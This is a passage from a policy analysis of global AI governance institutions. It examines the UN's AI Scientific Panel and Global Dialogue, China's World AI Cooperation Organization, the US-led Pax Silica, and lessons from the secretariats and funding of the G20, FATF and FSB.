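The resolution contains no rules on how the Panel should weigh evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government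 influence. The Panel therefore has to write its own rules, whereas a plenary of member states sets them for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels.

### Who does the staff work

The General Assembly asked Guterres to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN's AI programmes. It did not name an office to take charge. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and wanted UN staff to stick to administration and logistics. They had seen UN agencies fight over mandates and donors, and lobby governments for a larger role at one another's expense.

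The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), headed by Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's first report (2026) lists 21 people in the secretariat.

| Employer | People | Work for the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 2 | Rapporteurs |
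| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| UN Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |
| UN University | 3 | Editing and help with drafting |

The three editors answer to the Panel for the content of its reports and to the UN University for everything else. This separates the people who help write the text from the office that organises the meetings and raises the money. The rapporteurs come from agencies with their own AI programmes, so those agencies also have more insight into the Panel's work than outsiders do.

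The Dialogue has a different secretariat, run jointly by the ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's office. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first session. The UN therefore has something very like Wyckoff's distributed secretariat, with several organisations lending staff to bodies that have none. The General Assembly asked for this arrangement, whereas nobody set up the wider network on purpose.

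The advisory body had also wanted a UN office for AI, but governments left that proposal out of the Compact. They asked instead for an office to coordinate the UN's work on digital technology in general, built on the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. This office, ODET, opened on 1 January 2025. It does some of what an AI office might have done, but its remit is much wider. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that Guterres asked for ten new posts, including a director and several policy and research officers. The General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets recommended against all ten, and governments followed its advice, so ODET had to begin with posts converted from the envoy's office.

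### Who pays

Relying on "existing resources" was a problem from the start. When Guterres presented the Panel's proposed members in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funding and that member states had an obligation to pay their dues (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

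Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, supported the Panel with money or in kind. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its job without them. The Panel's members are unpaid. The Slovak foreign ministry, two German political foundations and the ASEAN Foundation helped people from developing countries attend the Dialogue.

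GPAI also relied on voluntary contributions and unpaid experts, and the uncertainty drove its staff away. The UN is in a somewhat better position because most of the Panel's secretariat staff work for UN offices that predate the Panel. But those offices can give them other work, and no donor has publicly promised to fund the Panel for the five years that Wyckoff considers the minimum.

### The first report

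More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel. The General Assembly appointed the 40 people on Guterres's list on 12 February 2026, and in March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue.

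The Panel found that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that decide early have little evidence to go on, while those that wait for more may miss their chance to intervene. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

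Much of the report is about people the leading AI companies serve badly. Developers optimise their models for a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or so languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A group of experts from the countries that build AI might well have missed this problem, which is a good argument for choosing experts from everywhere.

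Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs refused to make policy recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly had already ruled out such recommendations in its resolution. Settling this in advance helps, because GPAI's experts and governments argued about it for years.

However, the Panel came close to a recommendation in one place. It described the AI summits, the OECD's partnership and the network of safety institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", wrote that governments, developers and scientists need more sustained ways to talk, and called a platform at the UN "one promising option". The history of the summits supports the Panel's account of the problem. But its suggested solution favours the UN, which employs the Panel's secretariat, and the Panel does not compare the UN with other possible hosts.

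### Doubts about its independence

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of either governments or industry. They could not tell whether governments filter the AI Panel's work as they do the climate panel's summary for policymakers. This doubt is the easiest of theirs to answer, because the United Nations states that it does not review or approve the findings, and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text.

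Their questions about money and personal interests are harder to dismiss. The Panel's report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, even though the General Assembly wanted contributions "made public in the interest of full transparency". Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report contains no individual declarations. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want published declarations, a standing committee that can exclude members from decisions where they have an interest, and a firewall between the scientists and ODET, which has its own policy aims.

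Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel handled disagreement. The Panel is supposed to record where scientists disagree, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and says only that no member is expected to endorse every point. The Panel warns that AI developers assess their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. In February, Britain had urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. Nearly five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for those procedures.

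Critics also say the report concentrates too much on the most advanced AI and on catastrophe, and too little on the harm existing systems do. This is partly a matter of judgment, since the report also has chapters on human rights, the economy and child safety. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so at least some of the criticism comes from people who wanted the Panel to exist.

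The short schedule probably explains some of these gaps. The members had less than five months between their appointment and publication, and they had to work out their methods while writing. The next report, due for the New York session in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the panel.

### Two scientific reports

The Panel's mandate is wider than that of the International AI Safety Report, and its members come from more places.

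| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution | Bletchley summit |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks of the most capable AI |
| Experts | 40 members | 33 writers, and an advisory panel |
| Who chooses them | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Chair picks the writers, governments nominate the advisers |
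| From African countries | 8 members | 3 government nominees |
| Policy recommendations | No | No |
| Secretariat | UN offices and agencies | Mostly Britain's AI Security Institute |

The United Nations contrasts the Panel's continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". If that phrase is meant to include the safety report, it is unfair, because the report had already gone through several editions and updates before the Panel first met. The central idea of the Panel's first report is the evidence dilemma, for which it cites the safety report's 2026 edition. One body in the regime complex is therefore already supplying expert analysis to another, and it helps that Bengio leads both.

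Losing a government's support also affects the safety report and the UN Panel differently. The United States no longer has a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel. It also objected to the UN Panel, but two of that panel's 40 members are American, and they can stay because they do not represent their government.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue met at Palexpo in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. More than 3,000 people took part, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers.

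Discussions followed four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its effects on society
- bridging the divides between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Beforehand the secretariat had collected 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to get the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The respondents are not a representative sample, but the split makes sense. Most countries buy their AI from abroad, and a ministry with no machine-learning experts cannot do much about the safety of an American or Chinese model. It has to put capacity first even if it cares about safety just as much.

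This also explains why a UN secretariat would be a poor replacement for the secretariat of the safety report or of the institutes' network. Staff who answer to 193 governments will tend to spend their time on what most of those governments want, and work on testing the most powerful models could easily come second.

The meeting ended without a negotiated text. In their summary, López and Tammsaar identified "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. Few governments, if any, would disagree with any of these. The United Nations defends the format by arguing that formal negotiation would make it harder for countries to take part on an equal footing.

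Guterres used the occasion to announce a child safety pledge and a network for building AI capacity. He also pressed for a global fund for AI, which the advisory body had proposed in 2024. An online Partnerships Hub displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and others. The hub could become the beginning of a proper register, but the UN describes it as a voluntary space to "mobilize and showcase" such efforts, and checking a year later whether promises were kept is much harder than displaying them.

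### Only one more session is certain

Tanner and colleagues report that people at a Brookings discussion in July noted that the Panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is assured of only one more meeting. That meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The resolution leaves open whether the Panel and the Dialogue will continue long term. The UN General Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue "annually" with no end date, and the UN calls it a recurring event, but the resolution sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. It then allows the General Assembly to decide whether to continue both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

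If governments let the Dialogue lapse, the Panel could have reports to finish and no meeting to present them at. Governments could also wind up the Panel early. Until the review, staff at ODET or the ITU can't know whether the series will become permanent or end, which makes it hard to ask a donor for several years of funding.

The handover between sessions has gone smoothly so far. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair the New York session, which gives them more than six months to prepare. They have a secretariat, the submissions and a published summary to work from, whereas a new host of the AI summits starts with hardly anything. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the next Secretary-General may care less about AI.

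Williams and Cha must also hold consultations among governments, a task López and Tammsaar did not have. These consultations, the closest the Dialogue comes to negotiation, are meant to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

### The ITU and UNESCO

Two of the organisations in the joint secretariat were working on AI long before the Dialogue existed. One is the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which develops technical standards. Its AI for Good summit ran at Palexpo from 7 to 10 July and opened before the Dialogue had ended. The programme covered the security of AI agents, deepfakes and energy demand, and included a workshop on testing AI that built on the ITU's standards work.

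The ITU also launched an AI for Good Global Commission that month with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission has chosen to prioritize the 2.2 billion people who still have no internet access, rather than the commitments AI companies made in Seoul or under the G7's code of conduct. It could press companies about those commitments, since few other bodies regularly bring presidents and AI executives together.

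UNESCO's main contribution is its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, the first global ethical framework for AI. Its staff maintain an online observatory to help governments apply the recommendation, though most governments had not taken up UNESCO's tools by 2024. Tucker and colleagues criticize the Panel for focusing on the weakness of untested frameworks when it could have built on instruments already in use, such as this recommendation. Three of the Panel's nine rapporteurs work for UNESCO, so a lack of contact is unlikely to explain this.

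In one week, the ITU helped to run the Dialogue, held its own summit, convened its new commission and co-hosted the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. A small delegation could cover all of them in one trip to Geneva. But the ITU keeps the Dialogue's papers while also running events that compete with the Dialogue for ministers, sponsors and attention, which is the kind of rivalry Oweke describes.

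### What governments want

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in 2025, but six months later the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member.

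The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States still came to Geneva, at a modest level. Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, spoke there about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Attending leaves the country room to take part in whatever it finds useful.

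The European Union has backed both bodies and cares most about the science. It urged the Panel's members to protect their independence. In Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

China wants capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the Panel, and wants its work to reflect countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, takes a similar position, calling for comprehensive international frameworks that give its members a fair part in shaping AI governance. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for existing commitments to be carried out with "financing & measurable progress". The General Assembly provided no new staff for such follow-up when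 it set up the Panel and the Dialogue.

### Universal membership and speed

The Panel's first report came 21 months after the Compact. Governments spent eleven of those months agreeing on the resolution and more than five choosing the members, and the scientists wrote the report in under five. The safety report's interim edition appeared six and a half months after the Bletchley summit commissioned it. The climate panel takes six to seven years for each round of assessments, and the biodiversity panel takes about three.

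Universal membership therefore seems to slow the founding of a body more than its daily work, as long as governments stay out of the drafting. But any substantial new task, such as having UN staff track what AI companies have promised, may first require another long negotiation among 193 governments.

### The UN as conductor

One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra, and leave new frameworks to others. In 2024, Klein and Patrick had pointed out that there was no such conductor. Tammsaar made a similar point when he called the Geneva meeting a "Dialogue of the dialogues" and told eTrade for all that without the UN "there is no place where all this would come together". The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026)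 proposes a step-by-step roadmap for the Dialogue, with the UN as its anchor.

There are good reasons for the UN to coordinate this work. It has permanent staff and nearly universal membership, and coordination would let the OECD keep collecting company reports and the institutes keep testing models. It would also require much less of governments than a merger.

The G7, the OECD and the summit hosts have not agreed to follow the UN's lead. Even the UN's own agencies are free to ignore the Panel and the Dialogue, because the resolution only "encourages" them to take the two into account. The committee that advised against ODET's ten posts also wanted a full map of the UN's existing coordination arrangements, so that the new office would not duplicate them. The UN will struggle to coordinate the work of others while it is still sorting out who coordinates its own digital work.

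American opposition makes it harder still. A coordinator has far less power than a regulator, but the United States objected even to a panel of scientists who cannot make recommendations. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to succeed if the United States were engaged.

Williams and Cha could test the idea in New York with little extra work. The Geneva programme already included a session comparing the forums, where speakers called for a move from principles to implementation. In May the co-chairs could invite the G7, the OECD, the institutes' network and the Swiss summit organisers to report on the promises they have not yet fulfilled, and have the joint secretariat publish the reports. Governments would then have some evidence of whether the UN can coordinate the others before they begin deciding in September whether the Dialogue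 should continue.

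## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led groupings

China has chosen a standing organisation with a founding treaty and a permanent headquarters, a design that most of AI governance avoids. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN's first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Once WAICO is running, it will allow a comparison between a single permanent body and a network of separate ones, which Wyckoff's claim has lacked.

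### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Tanner and colleagues recount that President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. In June 2026 Chinese officials were speeding up preparations and inviting all countries to join (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

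No country had formally announced its membership before the treaty signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The first 29 signatories were China, twelve other Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

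After signing the treaty, each country has to approve it at home. China approved it first, in early November. Russia's government followed on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, as the Russian journalist Казаков (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. China therefore seems to be keeping the treaty's records.

WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in just under a year, although Cihon and colleagues warned that governments are slow to build large institutions. GPAI took two years to launch with half as many countries. China did most of the pushing for WAICO, as Britain did for the International AI Safety Report, and the agreement seems to place few obligations on its signatories. WAICO has not started work, so the delays may still be to come.

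### What the agreement sets up

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the signing (2026).

The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) that the treaty also covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making and membership. A charter, decision rules and terms of membership would give WAICO at least three of the five points on the formalisation scale of Guey and colleagues, who gave it one point when it was only a plan.

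China's public accounts of the treaty do not describe WAICO's organs, explain how its members will vote, give a budget or say how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect. For a secretariat, the budget may matter most. If China pays for everything, the staff will have steady funding but will depend on one government. If WAICO relies on voluntary contributions from its members, it could have the same trouble with funding and staff turnover that GPAI had.

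For now China's foreign ministry does the work of a secretariat for the World AI Cooperation Organization. It organised the signing ceremony, arranged for latecomers to sign and is still recruiting members. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 9 November that China would push to get the organisation running and concentrate on practical cooperation with the global South (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

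The work is to fall into three areas:

- Helping countries build the capacity to use AI, through training, technical cooperation, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source software.
- Supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. This could be its most important function, because standards influence which products a country can easily buy.

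### The case for WAICO

Xi presented the new organisation as China's answer to a call from the global South (Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) makes the argument more fully in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), saying that AI governance lags behind the technology's rapid advance, is badly fragmented, and gives developing countries far too small a part.

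The complaint about representation is well founded. GPAI and the network of AI safety institutes each have one African member, while at least 13 African countries have signed the WAICO agreement. Joining GPAI requires the consent of every existing member, whereas China says WAICO is open to all countries.

WAICO's priorities also match what governments asked for at the UN, where governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. A government with few AI specialists can probably do more with training and a free Chinese model than with a code of conduct for companies based elsewhere. TNW reports that China describes its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI.

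The complaint about fragmentation is a less convincing argument for WAICO, since a new organisation adds to the more than one hundred that already exist. WAICO would reduce fragmentation only if governments moved work there from other bodies, and so far no government has announced that it will.

### What sceptics can object to

The most serious objection to WAICO is that its members promise very little. In the Chinese account, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or put "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. WAICO's three areas of work do not include testing advanced models, collecting reports from developers or setting thresholds for severe risk. Safety is among its aims, but no published plan explains what its staff would do about safety.

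That is a fair criticism of WAICO as a way to govern advanced AI, but it also applies to many of its rivals. The OECD, however, at least collects reports under the G7's code, and WAICO's announced programme includes nothing similar.

Most of Africa's 54 countries have not signed, but this is a weak objection to a body whose membership is about a third African. The absence of Western governments is a bigger limitation. The United States, Canada, Britain and the EU's members were not among the first 29 signatories, and the presence of Russia, Belarus and Iran will make it harder for European governments to join later.

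American developers are therefore outside the reach of WAICO's members. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The OECD and the G7 have a smaller gap, because they include the United States but not China.

China also has commercial reasons to found such a body. It is easily the largest producer of AI among the known members, so a service that matches buyers with suppliers will often direct buyers to Chinese companies. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China had been "making inroads" with South-East Asian countries through capacity-building. These commercial interests give members a reason to ask who chooses the suppliers and who writes the standards, though they don't necessarily make the help less useful.

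### Competitive regime creation

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane write that dissatisfied states that cannot change an institution from within may take the issue to another existing body or found a new one to challenge the old one's rules. They call the second strategy "competitive regime creation". It requires an existing institution with established rules, a coalition that is unhappy with it, and a new institution whose rules conflict with the old ones or change them substantially.

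WAICO meets the first two conditions fairly well. The OECD had adopted its principles and the G7 its code before Li proposed WAICO, and China was plainly dissatisfied with a system in which rich democracies wrote such texts without it. But China was never a member of either body, so it is not leaving one to form WAICO.

The third condition is harder to meet. WAICO has yet to publish any rules, and a promise to avoid unnecessary constraints does not contradict a voluntary code. For now, it competes more for members and influence than over rules. This could change if it harmonises standards around Chinese practice, because a company in Indonesia might then have to meet one set of standards at home and another to sell in Europe.

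China presents WAICO as support for the UN, and António Guterres attended the signing. WAICO and the UN may still compete for the same ministers and donors, because most governments want capacity-building from the UN's panel and dialogue as well.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department, by contrast, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Tanner and colleagues report that this brought the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than twelve affiliated countries took part.

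The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, in which the United States and 34 other countries backed a pro-growth approach to AI. WAICO has a similar number of signatories, 38, and both groupings put the spread of AI and its economic benefits ahead of limits on advanced systems.

Pax Silica has money for a specific job, which few AI bodies have. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three funding agreements of between $1 million and $50 million. The money comes from the Pax Fund, which reuses part of an international technology fund created under the CHIPS Act, an American law to support chip-making. A $50 million agreement would cover Wyckoff's minimum budget for an international body for at least seven years.

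The planned project is a digital system that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so they can clear customs faster. It starts with Panama's ports and customs authorities and will expand to other members if the trial succeeds. The task is narrow, has a visible result, and doesn't require agreement on what safe AI means.

WAICO is a treaty organisation and Pax Silica rests on a declaration, but in each case a single ministry in the leading country currently runs the grouping. Neither has been tested by a change of host. The State Department will remain after the next American election, but a new administration could redirect the Pax Fund, as this one redirected the money that created it.

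### Talks between the United States and China

In July 2026, the American and Chinese governments were preparing their first official talks on AI under President Trump, TNW reported. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that the talks began in September.

According to the UN panel, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agreement between them on advanced AI would therefore cover far more of the technology than one among WAICO's members or among the G7's other six countries. The two governments' talks could also cover military AI, which is outside the remit of the UN's panel and dialogue.

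Two governments can talk without a shared secretariat, since each can prepare its own papers and keep its own notes. But other countries may not learn what the two have agreed, and no outside office has the job of reminding the two governments of it.

### Where the groupings connect

Several WAICO signatories already belong to other parts of the regime complex.

| WAICO signatory | Other AI groupings |
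|---|---|
| Brazil | GPAI |
| Serbia | GPAI, whose ministers it hosted in December 2024 |
| Brunei | Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica; the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission |
| Togo | The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission |

Kazakhstan joined the American grouping in late June and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later, which suggests that at least one government sees no need to choose between them. China's assurance that WAICO leaves members free to work with others makes joining both easier.

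Despite the shared members, WAICO has announced nothing like the G7's arrangement with the OECD for collecting company reports, either with the OECD or with the institute network. Its closest tie is to the UN, whose Charter and Digital Compact it promises to support, but the Chinese account of its plans describes cooperation with the UN and other organisations only as something members will explore.

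Two groups could also end up duplicating each other's work on testing models. At the ITU's summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. The institute network's ten members already do this among themselves. Even they have had to compare code to reconcile their scores, so two groups that never meet would struggle to compare results. The ITU is one of the few places where they could meet, because both Chinese and Western organisations take part in it.

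Wyckoff wrote about the network of institutions ten months before Li proposed WAICO, and took most examples of bodies that carry work forward from the G7, the OECD and their partners. The evidence for continuity is still strongest there. Wyckoff also co-wrote the 2026 account by Tanner and colleagues, which describes China as having "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". If China builds one, the OECD may go on acting as a secretariat for its own members and partners, but it would need an invitation to do so for China's organisation.

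Brazil and Serbia are best placed to arrange one, since they belong to both. Before WAICO hires its first staff, they could also warn its other members about how uncertain funding hurt GPAI's secretariat.

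## Older bodies with rotating chairs

WAICO's founders chose a treaty and a permanent headquarters. Governments that cooperate on tax, money laundering and banking have used lighter arrangements for decades to cope with changing chairs. The G20 borrows staff from other organisations. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, has its own secretariat inside the OECD's headquarters. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system, has a small office in Basel. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, pays almost all of the FSB's costs.

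None of the three rests on a treaty or can legally bind its members, so they are a closer match for the AI bodies than the climate and ozone secretariats are. They also give a sense of how many staff a standing office needs. The FATF had 68 staff in the year to June 2024 (FATF, 2025), and the FSB averaged 38 in the year to March 2026 (FSB, 2026).

| | G20 | FATF | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | None | 68 | 38 |
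| Yearly cost | No common budget | €14.3 million | 15.2 million Swiss francs |
| Who pays | The host, and the organisations that lend staff | Members | The BIS (98 per cent) |
| Chair | A country, for one year | A senior official, for two years | A senior official whom members choose |
| Head of staff | None | Members appoint, on the president's proposal | Members appoint |
| Follow-up | Mostly left to other organisations | Published reviews of countries, and public lists of those with serious gaps | Reviews of countries and progress reports |

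### The G20 and its borrowed staff

The G20's troika passes knowledge from one host to the next, but outside organisations do much of the analysis. The OECD takes part in all G20 working groups and supplies data, reports and proposals, according to the German information portal Kooperation international. The OECD has worked with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on growth strategies, with the International Labour Organization on youth employment and with the World Trade Organization on monitoring trade. These organisations attend at the invitation of each presidency, so a new chair could leave them out.

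The OECD's work on taxing multinational companies shows how long such an arrangement can last. A multinational can put its patents in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties for using them, so that its profits appear there. G20 leaders backed OECD work on the problem in 2012, when Mexico held the presidency. The OECD produced a plan of 15 actions in 2013, under Russia, and its main reports in 2015, under Turkey. In 2016, under China, it opened the work to countries outside the OECD and the G20. In 2021, under Italy, the project's tenth presidency, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals.

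The minimum tax works even if some low-tax countries stay out. If a subsidiary earns €100 million and pays 5 per cent tax locally, the parent company's home government can charge roughly another 10 per cent, or €10 million, to reach the 15 per cent minimum, though the rules exempt some profit linked to local staff and buildings. OECD staff designed this rule with officials from finance ministries, who could then put it into national law.

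But many of the countries affected by the OECD's proposals had no vote in the OECD. In 2011, eight of the G20's 19 member countries, including China, India and Brazil, were not OECD members. Velasco and colleagues call the OECD's role in the G20 controversial and cite Wouters and Van Kerckhoven's article *The OECD and the G20* (2011). The complaint is that the OECD gained influence over non-members by doing the G20's staff work. Whoever collects the data and drafts the options has a good deal of say over what ministers discuss, and the OECD's staff answer to OECD members.

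The OECD also wanted this role. Ángel Gurría, then its secretary-general, made supporting informal groups such as the G20 one of his main ambitions while the OECD's legitimacy was in question. The title of the political scientist Rewizorski's *A partnership of convenience* is a fair description of the relationship.

Opening the tax talks to new participants on an equal footing in 2016 met part of the complaint. But in November 2023 African countries won a UN vote, by 125 to 48, to start work on a tax convention there, with most OECD members voting against. Countries that distrust a borrowed secretariat can therefore move the subject to another body, even after a decade of successful work.

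A powerful government can also abandon a deal. OECD staff kept the tax project going under ten different chairs, but they could not make the United States, the largest economy, accept the 2021 agreement. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States, and that June the G7 agreed that American multinationals should be exempt from the minimum tax.

### The Financial Action Task Force

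The G7 set up the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989. According to the brochure *25 years and beyond*, the FATF had no secretariat until 1992, when it created one at the OECD's headquarters but independent of the OECD. Governments renewed the FATF's mandate for fixed periods until 2019, when ministers made it open-ended. The first AI summit took place only three years ago, so by this standard the AI bodies are not taking especially long to establish themselves.

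The FATF also changed how it hands over the chair. The presidency used to last one year, after which the vice-president took over. Under the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019), members choose a president for two years and a vice-president whose two-year term starts halfway through the president's. Each vice-president serves one year under the old president and one under the new. Jeremy Weil of Canada, for example, became vice-president in July 2023 under Raja Kumar of Singapore, a year before Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico became president.

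A FATF president has less freedom than a G7 chair to pursue national priorities. The president "owes his/her duty entirely to the FATF", and ministers meet every two years to set the FATF's strategic priorities. Presidents still bring their own interests. *A Whole New World for the Financial Action Task Force?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, notes that de Anda Madrazo had long promoted access to banking for people without accounts and made it a priority. But it had to fit into a programme that ministers had agreed.

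The secretariat keeps the records, manages the money and supports the working groups. The career of one official, Vincent Schmoll, shows its value most clearly. He joined in 1998 and had advised 24 presidents by the time he died in February 2024. The G7 and the AI summits have nobody in a comparable position.

Nearly three quarters of the FATF's budget goes on staff. Each member pays a basic fee plus an amount based on the size of its economy. Funding is a concern even here, because voluntary contributions from some members for particular projects make up 34 per cent of the budget. In April 2024 ministers promised to increase core funding so that the secretariat could plan and hire with more certainty. The budget had already grown from the €12.9 million reported for an earlier year in AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, although the staff had shrunk slightly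 from 71.

These figures also give a rough check on Wyckoff's estimate of $5 million to $7 million a year for a new international AI body. The FATF spends about €210,000 per staff member, including travel, translation and rent. At that rate, Wyckoff's budget would pay for between 20 and 30 people, about the size of the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel or a little larger. That many people could keep records and follow up on commitments, but could hardly review countries in depth.

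China, India, Brazil and South Africa belong to the FATF, although none is an OECD member. An office in the OECD's building can therefore serve a wider group if the group chooses its own head of staff and controls its own budget, an independence that GPAI lacks.

### Reviews with consequences

The FATF's follow-up is much tougher than anything in AI governance. Members agree to "mutual evaluations", in which experts from other governments examine whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work. The FATF publishes the results and later checks whether the country has fixed the faults. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards, so the system covers more than 200 countries and territories.

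The FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list", and they must report on their progress. At a meeting in February 2025, members removed the Philippines from the list and added Laos and Nepal (AML Analytics, *Outcomes of the second FATF Plenary*). The FATF can also call for countermeasures against the worst cases, and at the same meeting it reaffirmed those against Iran (Willkie, 2025).

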